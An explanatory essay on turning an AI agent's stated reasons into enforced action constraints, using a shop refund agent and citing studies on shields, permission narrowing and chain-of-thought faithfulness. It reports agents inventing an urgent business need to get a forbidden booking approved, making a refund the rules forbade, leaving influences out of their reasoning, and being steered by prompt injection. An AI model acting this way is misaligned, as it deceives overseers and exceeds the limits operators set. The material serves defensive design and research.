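# Compiling a language model agent's stated reasons into hard action constraints

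## What it means to turn a stated reason into an enforced rule

A language model agent is a program that lets a language model act as well as write. The model can request that software look up a record, send a message or move money. Agents often justify their actions in ordinary language as they take them. Such a justification is called a *stated reason*, whether or not it caused the action. Compiling a stated reason means translating it into formal rules. A separate program checks every action the agent attempts against these rules and blocks any action that breaks them. The methods come from temporal logic, access control, and reinforcement learning, which trains software by reward.

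The running example is a shop's refund agent with six tools: `verify_customer`, `ask_manager`, `notify`, `refund`, `reject` and `done`. A customer complains about a delivery, and the agent outputs this explanation: "The parcel arrived broken and the order belongs to this customer, so I will refund it. The refund is under 200 euros, so no manager needs to approve it." This reads rather like a policy, but whether a program could enforce it depends first on how agents take actions.

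### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Other agents use much the same cycle. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message, which ends the cycle, or a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as `refund(order=81, amount=150)`. The harness runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. In some systems, including the refund agent, the model stops by calling `done`, and a program can refuse that call.

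The model only produces text. The harness turns that text into an action, so ordinary code can inspect the request before it reaches the payment system. Codex records the model's reasoning and its tool call as separate items. Enforcement normally checks only the call, so the explanation that came with `refund(order=81, amount=150)` has no effect on the check unless somebody has translated it into a rule.

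The *trace* is the ordered record of tool calls and their results in one run. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a system that holds agents to company manuals, represents it as a list `[o₀, α₁, o₁, …, αₗ, oₗ]`, where `o₀` is the task, each `α` is a tool call and each later `o` is the response to it. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also records relevant facts from the tools' own data just before each call, such as whether a proposed refund goes to the customer's original payment method. Without this step, the program checking the rule could lack a fact it needs, because the agent may never have looked it up.

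### Asking and enforcing

The easiest way to impose a rule is to write it in the prompt. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), a guide to the company's coding agent, warns that the model usually follows such an instruction but can fail to in a long session, an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains planted commands (a prompt injection). For anything that must never happen, the guide recommends permissions or a hook, which is code that the harness runs before a tool call and that can block the call. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, after a denial the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result and typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

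Kamath and colleagues describe a case where a rule in the prompt failed to prevent a forbidden refund. In a simulated shop from the benchmark τ-bench, the system prompt required refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card demanded the money on PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the PayPal refund. When Kamath and colleagues used Agent-C to make the same rule a precondition of the return tool, the agent refused and passed the case to a human. Across their tests, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones may well break fewer prompted rules. A much weaker model would also reach 100% with Agent-C, because Agent-C blocks every call that fails the check.

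A *hard constraint* is a rule that a program outside the model enforces by blocking any action that violates it. The *specification* is the complete set of formal rules that the program enforces. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that an operator cannot trust the model's plan, and so cannot rely on it to enforce its own limits. AWS therefore places the check in a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the gateway refuses every call that no policy permits.

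### Whose text becomes the rule

This argument poses a problem for compiling an agent's own reasons, because the agent is the untrusted party. The relevant text includes the operator's written rules, the user's request, and the agent's own explanation. Codex ranks its prompt items by role, in the order system, developer, user, assistant, which puts the model's own earlier messages last.

Few working systems compile the agent's own explanation. Most compile the operator's rules or the user's request. In Agent-C, the developer writes the rules. In MENTOR, language models translate an operator's manual into rules, and AWS's service does the same with an administrator's instructions in English. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) derives short-lived permissions from the user's request.

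In an experiment by Anand and colleagues, a travel manual forbade business class on flights under six hours unless there was an urgent business need. Unshielded agents whose bookings were rejected often invented an urgent need and tried again. A program that accepted the agent's explanation as grounds for permission would have allowed the booking. MENTOR blocked it because only an urgent need in the user's own request counted.

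Zheng and colleagues offer a more general remedy. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open one issue in a named code repository. Text from the PDFs may fill the spreadsheet but never supply the repository's name. A language model proposes the permissions, a deterministic checker decides on them, and no proposal can exceed what the user authorised. When Zheng and colleagues instead merged all sources into a single trusted one, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events that it should have refused.

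The useful idea here is *narrowing*, which means letting a statement remove permissions from the agent but never add any. The design of Zheng and colleagues has no place for the agent's explanation as a source of authority, but narrowing would suit it. If the refund agent states that it will refund only this order, a program can close off every other order for the rest of the run, and little is lost if the statement was careless. "No manager needs to approve it" is a claim of permission, and under narrowing it has no effect on the shop's approval rule. (How far an agent's reasons reflect what drives its actions is a separate, empirical matter.)

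### Taking the refund explanation apart

The agent's two sentences combine factual claims, an implicit purpose and a rule. The agent claims that the parcel arrived broken, that the order belongs to this customer and that the refund is under 200 euros. The purpose is to compensate the person who paid for the broken goods. The rule is that refunds under 200 euros need no manager.

Each claim needs *grounding*, which means a way to decide whether it is true of the actual situation. The program can read the amount from the arguments of the `refund` call. Checking who owns the order depends on what `verify_customer` returns. None of the six tools can establish that the parcel was broken, so the program would have to rely on the customer's word, or on a photograph and a second model to judge it. This is awkward because the breakage is what justifies the refund.

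The rule has a gap as well. "Under 200 euros, so no manager" grants a permission, and taken literally it leaves open what happens at 200 euros and above. Most readers will infer a threshold. A compiler has to get that threshold from somewhere, and the safest place is the shop's own policy. The explanation also takes for granted that somebody checks ownership before paying, and it is silent on how a case should end. With the shop's policy filling these gaps, the specification has three rules:

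- **R1:** no refund before the customer is verified.
- **R2:** a refund of 200 euros or more needs a manager's approval.
- **R3:** the case ends in a refund or a rejection.

### Writing the rules over a trace

R1 and R2 are *safety properties*, which state what must never happen. An agent breaches either one by making a particular call, which a program can refuse. R3 is an *obligation*, which states what must happen before the run ends. The agent breaches it by not doing something, so the breach is definite only when the agent stops.

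*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a formal language for such statements about order in time. Three of its operators are enough here:

- `G p` ("globally") means that `p` holds at every step up to the end of the run.
- `F p` ("eventually") means that `p` holds at some step before the run is over, the last step included.
- `p W q` ("weak until") means that `p` holds at every step until `q` first holds, and right to the end if `q` never does.

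With `o` standing for one order, the rules become:

| Rule | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | `¬refund(o) W verified(o)` | safety property |
| R2 | `G (large_refund(o) → approved(o))` | safety property |
| R3 | `F (refunded(o) ∨ rejected(o))` | obligation |

The symbols `¬`, `→` and `∨` stand for "not", "implies" and "or". Much of a rule's meaning depends on how its terms are defined. `refund(o)` is true when the agent attempts a refund, `large_refund(o)` when the attempt is for 200 euros or more, and `refunded(o)` only when the tool's result confirms payment. `verified(o)` requires a successful check that this customer owns this order, and `approved(o)` requires that the trace already contains a manager's approval of this refund. Agent-C's rule for looking up an order is similarly specific, requiring that the agent has called the identity lookup, that the lookup succeeded, and that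 the identity it returned matches the order's owner.

The rule also needs the `o`, because without it, verifying one customer would allow refunds for every other customer whose case came up in the same run. Anand and colleagues likewise track each travel route separately, so that a distance check for Toronto–Chicago cannot allow a booking to Montreal.

Computer scientists first used LTL for programs that may run forever, where no finite run can show that `F p` is false because `p` might still become true. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi examined LTL on traces that end. There, `F p` means that `p` holds at some point up to the last step, so a program can decide whether R3 was satisfied when the agent calls `done`. They note that "liveness", the usual name for "eventually" properties, fits poorly here because it often refers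 to properties that no finite run can decide.

Some familiar formulas also change meaning on finite traces. Over an infinite run, `G F p` requires `p` to hold infinitely often, but on a finite trace it requires only that `p` hold at the last step. A shop that wants a notification after every complaint should write `G (complaint → F notified)`, which has the same meaning on both kinds of trace.

### Masks and shields

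An *action mask* is the set of actions, or of output tokens, that the agent cannot use at a given step. When a refund case opens, R1 puts `refund` in the mask and R3 puts `done` in it. A program can apply a mask in several places. AWS's gateway removes a tool from the agent's tool list if the current policies would always refuse it. MENTOR can also apply a mask during text generation by giving zero probability to any token that could lead only to a forbidden tool's name.

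A *shield* is a component, computed from a specification, that blocks or replaces actions that violate the specification or would make a later violation unavoidable. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, distinguishes pre-shielding, which restricts the agent's options before it chooses, from post-shielding, which replaces an unsafe choice afterwards.

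The clause about later violations makes a shield more than a simple check. Suppose the shop allows ten calls per case, the tenth must be `done`, and the agent has made eight calls without reaching a decision. No rule mentions `notify`, but the shield blocks it because calling it now would leave only `done`, and R3 would be violated. A shield with absolute guarantees must also allow for the worst possible response from outside systems. The payment service might return an error, so the shield blocks `refund` as the ninth call too. That leaves only `reject`, which meets the specification but denies a refund to a customer with a broken parcel.

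### Three tests of success

A compiled reason can fail in three ways, and each needs its own test. The first test is whether the formal rule means the same thing as the original sentence. An example policy in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, written in AWS's access-control language Cedar, fails this test in a small way. It is supposed to limit refunds to "$500 or less", but the code requires `amount < 500`, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. R2 has a similar boundary at 200 euros, where one wrong symbol would let a refund of exactly that amount skip the manager.

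The second test is whether the program enforces the rule without exception. A check covers only the calls that pass through it. Codex's sandbox, for example, confines its own shell tool, but tools from external servers have to enforce their own limits, as Bolin notes. Obligations are harder to enforce because a program can refuse `done` but cannot make the agent do anything useful instead. In one set of benchmark tests, MENTOR stopped refusing `done` after 25 tool calls, even with duties outstanding. Agent-C has a special error outcome for runs that end when required calls may still be missing. R1 and R2 can hold without exception if every route to the payment system passes the check. For R3, these systems offer a weaker guarantee that either the agent meets the obligation or the run ends with a known failure.

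The third test is whether enforcing the rule serves its purpose. An agent that rejects every case without examining it satisfies R1, R2 and R3. As R2 is currently written, so does an agent that splits a 300-euro refund into two payments of 150 to avoid asking the manager. Measurements also show that compliance doesn't guarantee usefulness. With Agent-C in place, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed to the rules in every run but completed only 75.2% of its tasks.

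## Judging how far the agent's own reason can be relied on

A rule compiled from an agent's own reason blocks an action only when the two disagree. If the refund agent writes that it will refund only order 81 and then does so, the rule has no effect. If it then tries to refund order 82, the program blocks the call, and it matters whether the sentence or the action was the mistake. So it helps to know how often agents depart from what they wrote, and in which direction.

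### From reasoning to conclusion to action

Poker is convenient for measuring how far an agent's stated reason can be relied on, because a program can compute a reasonable move for every hand. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) has language models play Texas Hold'em in a simulator and splits each decision into two steps. The model first reasons to a conclusion, such as "call", and then outputs a structured action for the simulator to carry out, and either step can fail while the other works.

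To check whether actions matched conclusions, Wang told the models to write the conclusion on its own line, in the form `DECISION: call`, just before the action. For comparison, Wang ran a simple parser that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" and kept the last one.

| Model | Disagreement, tagged line | Responses with a tag | Disagreement, free text | Responses the parser could read |
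|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 95% | 26.4% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | 100% | 22.0% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | 62% | not meaningful | under 1% |

Most of the disagreement in the free-text column comes from parsing errors. Models often mention a move before rejecting it, and the parser took the rejected move as the model's choice. A better parser would presumably reduce the disagreement, but Wang's result shows how easily a program can misread an agent that did what it had decided to do.

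The step from reasoning to conclusion went wrong much more often. Here Wang also had the models write out their inputs and their rule. The inputs were equity (the share of the pot that a hand should win on average) and pot odds (the price of staying in divided by the size of the pot after paying it). For example, paying 10 into a pot that then holds 60 gives pot odds of 0.167. The rule was to fold if equity is below pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

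In one logged decision, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. The rule required a raise, since 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217. Haiku called instead, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength" against several opponents.

This was common. Judged against a reference move computed by simulation, Haiku made 653 errors in cases where Wang could read all four lines. Bad estimates of equity accounted for 37.8% of them and close decisions for 28.8%. In the remaining 33.4%, or 218 cases, Haiku broke the rule it had just restated. In all but one of these, it erred towards caution, calling, checking or folding where its own rule required a raise. If Haiku had simply been bad at comparing numbers, it should have erred in both directions.

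Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without qualitative caveats, cut these departures from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. The pattern also depends on the model: only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's readable errors were of this kind. (Wang's comparison of a stated rule with a stated decision doesn't depend on the reference move being good poker, which is just as well, since the reference is a rough heuristic.)

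In these results, a rule built from the tagged conclusion would almost never have blocked anything. A rule built from Haiku's restated policy would have blocked at least 11% of its decisions, nearly always overruling a cautious move in favour of a bolder one. That may be fine in poker, but in the shop it could mean blocking a call to `ask_manager` because the agent had written that refunds under 200 euros need no manager, which would hardly improve safety. It seems wiser to compile only the parts of a reason that rule something out for the agent, not the parts that commit it to going ahead.

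### Reading a field instead of prose

The practical lesson from the two parsers is that a compiler should read a tagged field and leave the surrounding prose alone. The refund agent could attach its self-imposed limits to the call:

```
{"tool": "refund", "order": 81, "amount": 150,
 "limits": {"orders": [81], "amount_below": 200, "max_refunds": 1}}
```

The agent can still explain itself in sentences for a human reader, but the program uses only `limits`, which also removes much of the guesswork about what "this order" refers to.

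Two details in Wang's data suggest some caution. DeepSeek-Reasoner left out the tag in 38% of responses, often because it ended its turn too early, so the program needs a default for a missing tag. The obvious default is to apply only the shop's own rules. Wang's models also wrote the tag and the action one right after the other in the same response, so their near-perfect agreement is weak evidence that an agent will keep to a limit it stated twenty tool calls ago. Wang's experiment didn't cover those longer stretches, where enforcement is most useful.

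### When a model knows better and acts anyway

An agent can also describe its situation correctly and then act against the description. Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied this with the open model gpt-oss-20b in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). The model saw a small grid drawn in text, with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal, and chose a direction at each step. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and chose that direction anyway. These cases don't show how often this happens.

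For a broader measure, they estimated what the model believed about its position by training small classifiers on its internal activations, and what it valued from the moves it chose. The belief-action gap is the value lost by taking action `a` when a better one was available given those beliefs:

`R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]`

Here `T(s, a)` is the state that action `a` leads to from state `s`, `g` is the value the model seems to place on a state, and `E` averages over the states the model might believe it is in. Reasoning brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs, but the mean gap was still 0.268, down from 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately. These figures are rough because the estimated values predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves on unseen states, even after reasoning.

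The timing results from Okcu and colleagues are more directly useful. They interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced a choice each time. The preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the reasoning text announced a choice, and the preference had almost always settled before the announcement, typically about 500 tokens earlier (a token is a word or part of one). Much of the later text may therefore justify a choice the model has already made.

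The text does still influence the model's choice of action, however. When the researchers appended a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to that choice in every case where it had given its eventual action a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases even where that probability was 95% or above. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases.

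Limits that the agent writes down before acting can influence the action as well as describe it, which is a good reason for a compiler to ask for them first. But an attacker who gets a sentence into the reasoning can change both the action and the explanation so that they still agree. The shop then couldn't use that agreement to judge whether the refund was legitimate.

The opposite pattern, a sound explanation paired with an unsound action, can at least serve as a warning sign. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of tool-call safety, flags cases where an agent's reasoning explicitly mentions a risk but the agent makes the forbidden call anyway. This method relies on text patterns and access to the model's reasoning, so it will miss some cases.

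### What the explanation leaves out

An explanation is *faithful* if it records what actually influenced the choice. Doubts about whether models' explanations are faithful go back at least to two papers from 2023. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts that pushed models towards particular answers, and found that the models' explanations left the cues out. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, and the final answer often stayed the same. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when models trained to reason at length relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

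Newer tests give more mixed results. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models science questions that each model could usually answer correctly, and planted a wrong answer in the prompt. Some prompts gave the wrong answer directly in the question's metadata, while others required the model to compute it. For example, a model might have to number the letters from A = 0 and work out (X + D) mod 4, which is 26 mod 4, or 2, and corresponds to option C.

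All eleven models followed the plain hints more often than chance would explain, and often did so without mentioning them. GPT-5.5 did this the most, giving the planted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer with no hint. When the hints required computation, most models gave the planted answer without mentioning the hint only about as often as they chose it with no hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these harder hints, but it mentioned nearly all of the ones it followed.

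The usual explanation is that a model has to write down a calculation it can't do in one go. That gives little support for trusting an agent's stated reason for a refund decision. An agent needs no calculation to be swayed by an angry customer or a note that the customer spends a lot, so these influences resemble the plain hints that models often left unmentioned.

Agents have a further problem because much of what influences them arrives through tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested 15 open-weight models on questions where the model could learn the user's leanings, for example on politics. They put identical text in either the user's message or a tool result, and counted how often the answer followed the user's preference while the reasoning contained no decision to do so. For every model, this happened more often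 with tool results, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

Asking for better explanations didn't reliably help. When Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute each piece of information to its source, the difference between the two channels narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models disclosed cues in the user's message less often. The experiment tested opinions and used a tool call the researchers wrote in advance, so the figures may not apply to payments. Still, a refund agent reads its order history and customer notes through tools, and its explanations seem most likely to omit those influences.

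These problems may get worse with scale. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

How much an omission matters depends on how the program uses the explanation. Suppose the agent refunds order 81 because the customer threatened a bad review, but writes that the parcel was broken. A program that treats this sentence as grounds for payment pays out on a false basis. The omission does no harm if the program only uses the sentence to rule out refunds on other orders, because that limit is valid whatever the real motive was.

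### Why narrowing cannot add permissions

The case for narrowing is that the agent's statement can never permit a call that the shop's rules forbid. Let `P` be the set of calls that the rules permit at a given moment, and `N` the set that the agent's statement leaves open. The program permits only calls in both sets, `P ∩ N`.

1. Any call in `P ∩ N` is in `P`, by the definition of intersection.
2. So `P ∩ N ⊆ P` for every `N`, including one that the agent invented or an attacker dictated.

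A later statement can only shrink the set again. Nothing in the argument requires the agent to be honest, competent or faithful.

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proves a closely related result for a system in which agents pass work to other agents. The person who starts a session declares what it is for, and the system checks that the declared resources and types of action are within the permissions already granted, so any action that fits the declaration also fits those permissions. When one agent hands work to another, the system allows only the resources, actions and classes of data that both agents are permitted. It also forbids any pair of actions that is forbidden for either agent, such as reading a confidential document and then sending something outside the company. Both rules can only narrow what is permitted.

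Muruaga's design lifts the ban on combining a forbidden pair of actions if the declared purpose explicitly authorises both. The proof still holds because it covers single actions, but the declaration has made a new sequence possible. Muruaga limits the risk by fixing these exceptions before the session starts, where the model can't change them. When the agent writes its reason during the run, the shop should leave this mechanism out and let the stated reason add forbidden combinations but never remove them.

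Narrowing the set of allowed calls can't create a new way to break R1 (no refund before verification) or R2 (a manager's approval from 200 euros), because every sequence of calls possible under the narrowed set was already possible under the original one. But it can stop the agent from meeting R3, the obligation to end the case in a refund or a rejection. Suppose the agent states that it will not reject a claim, and the program therefore blocks `reject`. If the payment service then fails, the agent can't end the case. An attacker who can influence the agent's statements could stall cases this way on purpose. A simple precaution is to let stated reasons narrow only `refund` and not the other five tools.

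The intersection must also be limited to permissions and exclude facts. "The refund is under 200 euros" is a restriction if the program treats it as a ceiling on the amount, but it grants a permission if the program accepts it as evidence that R2 doesn't apply. R2 requires approval for large refunds, so a false statement that the refund is small would remove that requirement.

### A declared purpose as an untrusted claim

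Some systems require the agent to give a reason but use it only in a limited way. In *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), the model declares an intent with every tool call. The program treats the intent as an untrusted claim and checks it against a list that the operator approved for that tool. If the intent is on the list and six other checks succeed, the program issues a short-lived signed token that permits the call. The other checks cover, for example, the source of sensitive arguments, earlier workflow steps and combinations of permissions that the operator has banned.

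The paper includes a policy for a banking tool called `send_money`. A version for the refund agent might look like this:

```
grant refund {
  action: write
  resource: "shop/refunds"
  intent: [damaged_goods, missing_parcel]
  requires: [verify_customer]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [order]
}
```

The agent has to pick one of two purposes. The resulting token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. `bound_params` makes the program trace where the order number came from. If the number appears only in untrusted text, such as a note attached to a delivery, the program refuses the call.

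The list of intents is a fairly weak barrier on its own. An agent can always declare `damaged_goods` to make a payout, and the program cannot check whether any goods were damaged. The declaration does prevent the agent from using a token issued for one purpose for another, and it leaves a record that an auditor can compare with the outcome. `requires` is also weaker than it looks, because it checks that the agent holds a valid token for `verify_customer`, not that the verification succeeded. The shop would still need R1.

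Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the checks together on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. They report that attacks succeeded in 33.23% of runs with GPT-5.4 unprotected and in none with AgentCap. Without attacks, GPT-5.4's task completion rate was 7.2 percentage points lower with AgentCap. The source check on arguments probably contributed more to the protection than the declared intent did, because it relies on information that the model doesn't control.

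### Combining several sources of authority

If the agent's reason can't supply authority, other sources have to. In IntentCap, the system by Zheng and colleagues that derives short-lived permissions from a user's request, each of four sources controls particular fields of a permission. The user's request supplies goals, destinations and approvals; workflow instructions supply the procedure; tool descriptions supply the form of the call; and results from the running system supply observed values. To fill in a destination, the program must be able to trace it to the words in the user's request that named it.

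Keeping sources separate matters even when they seem harmless. When Zheng and colleagues merged only the running system's results with the tool descriptions, the checker accepted 43% of the events it should have refused. They obtained these figures by replaying recorded events and have not yet tested the system against live attacks. Under the same principle, the refund agent's order number would come from the complaint, the price from the order record and the approval from the manager. The agent's explanation could only tighten the values supplied by those sources.

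*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) arranges authority as a chain. A trusted program turns the user's authorisation into an initial grant that lists a purpose, the kinds of data involved, and the permitted operations and destinations. An agent may pass all or part of the grant to a helper but cannot widen it in any respect. Cancelling a grant cancels everything derived from it. The purpose is a plain text label that adds no authority, because the program still checks the data, operation and destination separately. Attacks that relied on a cleverly worded purpose therefore failed.

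Experiments by Tran-Truong and colleagues also show the limits of narrowing. With a carefully drawn initial grant, the program blocked all 45 attacks in one benchmark. When the researchers added a single convenient external destination to the grant, 30 of the 45 succeeded, even though the enforcing program was unchanged. Intersection keeps the agent within `P`, but if `P` is too permissive, the program can enforce it perfectly and still allow attacks.

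Even a well-drawn grant has a more basic limit. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if a program ignores the content of messages and lets an agent send harmless ones to a destination that outsiders can read, it must also let the agent send secrets there. Nothing the program checks distinguishes the two requests, so it must allow both or block both.

The same argument applies directly to refunds. `refund(order=81, amount=150)` is the same call whether the parcel arrived broken or intact, so a program that checks only the customer, the order and the amount can't tell the two cases apart. A milder version of the problem appeared in Muruaga's tests, where 14 of the 18 attacks that got through did so because the attacker's action, usually creating a calendar event, was in the same category as the work the user had asked for.

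### The refund explanation, clause by clause

Under these principles, the clauses of the refund agent's explanation call for different treatment.

| Clause | Treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "I will refund it" | May restrict | Blocks refunds for every other order during this run |
| "The refund is under 200 euros" | May restrict | Sets a ceiling on refunds for this order |
| "The order belongs to this customer" | Needs outside evidence | Counts only once `verify_customer` confirms it |
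| "The parcel arrived broken" | Needs outside evidence | Counts only with a photograph or another check |
| "No manager needs to approve it" | Ignored | R2 alone decides whether a manager must approve |

The restriction in the first row comes from the word "it", which refers to one order. The clause doesn't require the agent to complete the refund, so `reject` stays available if the customer turns out to be somebody else.

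The ceiling should apply to the total refunded on the order. The agent wrote of a single refund under 200 euros, so a second payment of 150 euros would exceed its limit. This also prevents an agent from splitting a 300-euro refund in two, but only if the agent has stated such a limit. An agent that intends to split the payment could leave the limit out, so the shop itself should put the total in R2.

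The clause about breakage remains the difficult one. If the shop can't check whether the parcel was broken, the program can either ignore the clause and allow any verified customer a refund under 200 euros, or refuse every refund until evidence arrives. The shop has to choose the policy, and the agent's confidence that the parcel was broken shouldn't influence the choice.

### Exceptions

The main objection to narrowing is that it discards good reasons along with bad ones. Suppose the broken item is a 240-euro heater, it is January, and the only manager is away until Monday. The agent writes, sensibly, that the customer can't wait and that it will refund the money now. A human employee might well be praised for making that decision. Under narrowing, the program ignores the reason and R2 blocks the refund.

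In Muruaga's tests on AgentDojo, the share of user tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval. It fell by 8.6 points when Muruaga simulated a person granting those approvals. These figures cover the whole system, not just narrowing, but they suggest that allowing approved exceptions recovers a fair share of the lost work.

The reply to the objection is that an exception should depend on facts that somebody other than the agent can check. The shop could add a rule that permits refunds up to 300 euros for heating equipment when the staff calendar shows no manager on duty. The agent's reason can then legitimately prompt the program to check the order record and the calendar, but the program decides whether to permit the refund from what it finds there. If the agent's statement were enough, agents could invent the emergency,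 as some did in the travel bookings that Anand and colleagues studied. A program could also demand a formal proof that the exception applies, but somebody would still have to establish the facts the proof starts from.

For cases nobody foresaw, the agent can ask a person. Muruaga's system then issues a single-use approval for one exact action, with its arguments and session fixed, so approval of a 240-euro refund on order 81 can't authorize anything else. This is slower than letting the agent decide, and the customer with the broken heater may have to wait. Written exceptions avoid the wait, but they contradict the rule they relax. R2 forbids the heater refund and the new rule permits it, so the specification must also state which rule takes precedence.

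## Writing reasons as rules that can conflict and be ranked

The heater refund requires one rule to take precedence over another. The temporal formulas for R1 and R2 can't express this, because a trace either satisfies a formula or breaks it. Research on machine ethics offers a format in which one rule can override another, and it matches the way agents explain themselves. For example, "The parcel arrived broken, so I will refund it" pairs a fact with an action that the fact supports.

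Philosophers call a fact that counts in favour of an action a *normative reason*. A stated reason may not be a normative reason, because an agent can state something false or irrelevant. An agent can also leave out a normative reason that applies.

### Reasons as default rules

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), the philosopher John Horty writes a reason as a default rule `X → Y`, meaning that X supports doing Y unless something stronger opposes it. A theory `⟨W, D, <⟩` consists of the facts of the case (`W`), the default rules (`D`), and a ranking of those rules (`<`), where `δ < δ′` means that `δ′` has priority over `δ`. Some pairs of rules may be unranked.

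Suppose a verified customer reports a broken parcel worth 150 euros, and it is this customer's third such claim in a month. Two duties now pull apart:

- `prompt`: broken parcel → refund at once
- `check`: repeated claims → no refund until a manager has reviewed the claim

To decide between them, Horty considers *scenarios*, which are sets of rules that a reasoner might accept together. A rule is *binding* in a scenario if it passes three tests:

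1. The facts, together with the scenario's conclusions, establish the rule's premise (the rule is *triggered*).
2. The same facts and conclusions do not contradict the rule's own conclusion.
3. No triggered rule of higher priority contradicts its conclusion (no rule *defeats* it).

A *proper scenario* contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. Two rules give four scenarios to try:

| Scenario | Binding rules, no ranking | Binding rules, `prompt < check` |
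|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | both | `check` |
| `prompt` | `prompt` (proper) | none |
| `check` | `check` (proper) | `check` (proper) |
| Both rules | none | none |

Without a ranking, the theory supports paying at once and also supports waiting. Once the shop ranks the fraud check higher, the theory supports only waiting.

### From reasons to allowed actions

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) used Horty's theory to build a shield for reinforcement learning agents. In their example, an agent on a grid has to carry a package across a narrow bridge between two shores as fast as it can. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent walks into somebody on the bridge, it pushes them in. The agent has one rule to wait while somebody is on the bridge and another to rescue anybody who is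 drowning. These rules conflict when a person on the bridge blocks the way to a person in the water.

At each step, the program goes through the following cycle:

1. It reads the labels of the current state, which list the morally relevant facts, such as "somebody is drowning".
2. For each triggered rule, it looks up the next actions that are compatible with the duty. If no action is compatible with all the duties, it adds to `W` that the agent can't fulfil them together.
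3. It computes the proper scenarios and, if there are several, picks one at random.
4. It intersects the sets of compatible actions for all the rules in that scenario. The agent then chooses freely within the intersection.
5. A *moral judge*, which can be a person or a program, examines the action. If the action was wrong, the judge returns the duty the agent should have followed and the fact that was the reason for it.
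6. The program adds this reason as a rule, if it is missing, and ranks it above every rule in the scenario it had picked.

In the bridge example, suppose the program picks the waiting rule. That rule blocks only the step towards the bridge, so the agent may stand idle while somebody drowns. The judge then returns "rescue, because somebody was drowning", and from then on rescuing outranks waiting.

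The refund case works the same way. `prompt` allows only `refund` as the next call, while `check` rules out `refund`, so the intersection is empty and the program records a conflict. Without a ranking, the program chooses at random whether the shop pays a suspicious claim. The random choice keeps the agent from freezing between two duties, which makes sense when somebody is drowning. A shop usually has time to send an unranked conflict to a person instead.

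If the order had cost 240 euros, `prompt` would allow only `refund`, R2 would block it, and the agent would have no call left. The program therefore has to apply the hard constraints, R1 and R2, before it checks for conflicts, so that it detects that a prompt refund is impossible.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) revised the method by separating moral constraints from moral goals. Not pushing people off the bridge is a constraint, which a shield can enforce while the agent continues its delivery. A rescue is a goal that takes several steps, so the program switches to a policy trained for rescues, which outputs one action in each state. Dargasz proves that this action also complies with every other rule in the chosen scenario, because if it broke one, that rule would conflict with the rescue rule, and a proper scenario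 cannot contain conflicting rules.

The proof is sound, but it depends on a narrow definition of compliance. Each goal allows exactly one next action, so two goals conflict whenever their learned policies select different next actions. Duties to refund the customer and to notify the warehouse would count as conflicting, although the agent could easily do one after the other.

The ranking step is also flawed because it puts the new rule above every rule in the chosen scenario, even those it doesn't conflict with. Suppose the refund agent paid the suspicious claim while also following a rule that protects the customer's purchase history. The judge objects that the agent should have checked for fraud. `check` now outranks `prompt`, as intended, but it also outranks the privacy rule, which the judge never mentioned. The mistake stays hidden until a fraud review needs the purchase history. Contradictory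 corrections can also rank a rule both above and below another. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work.

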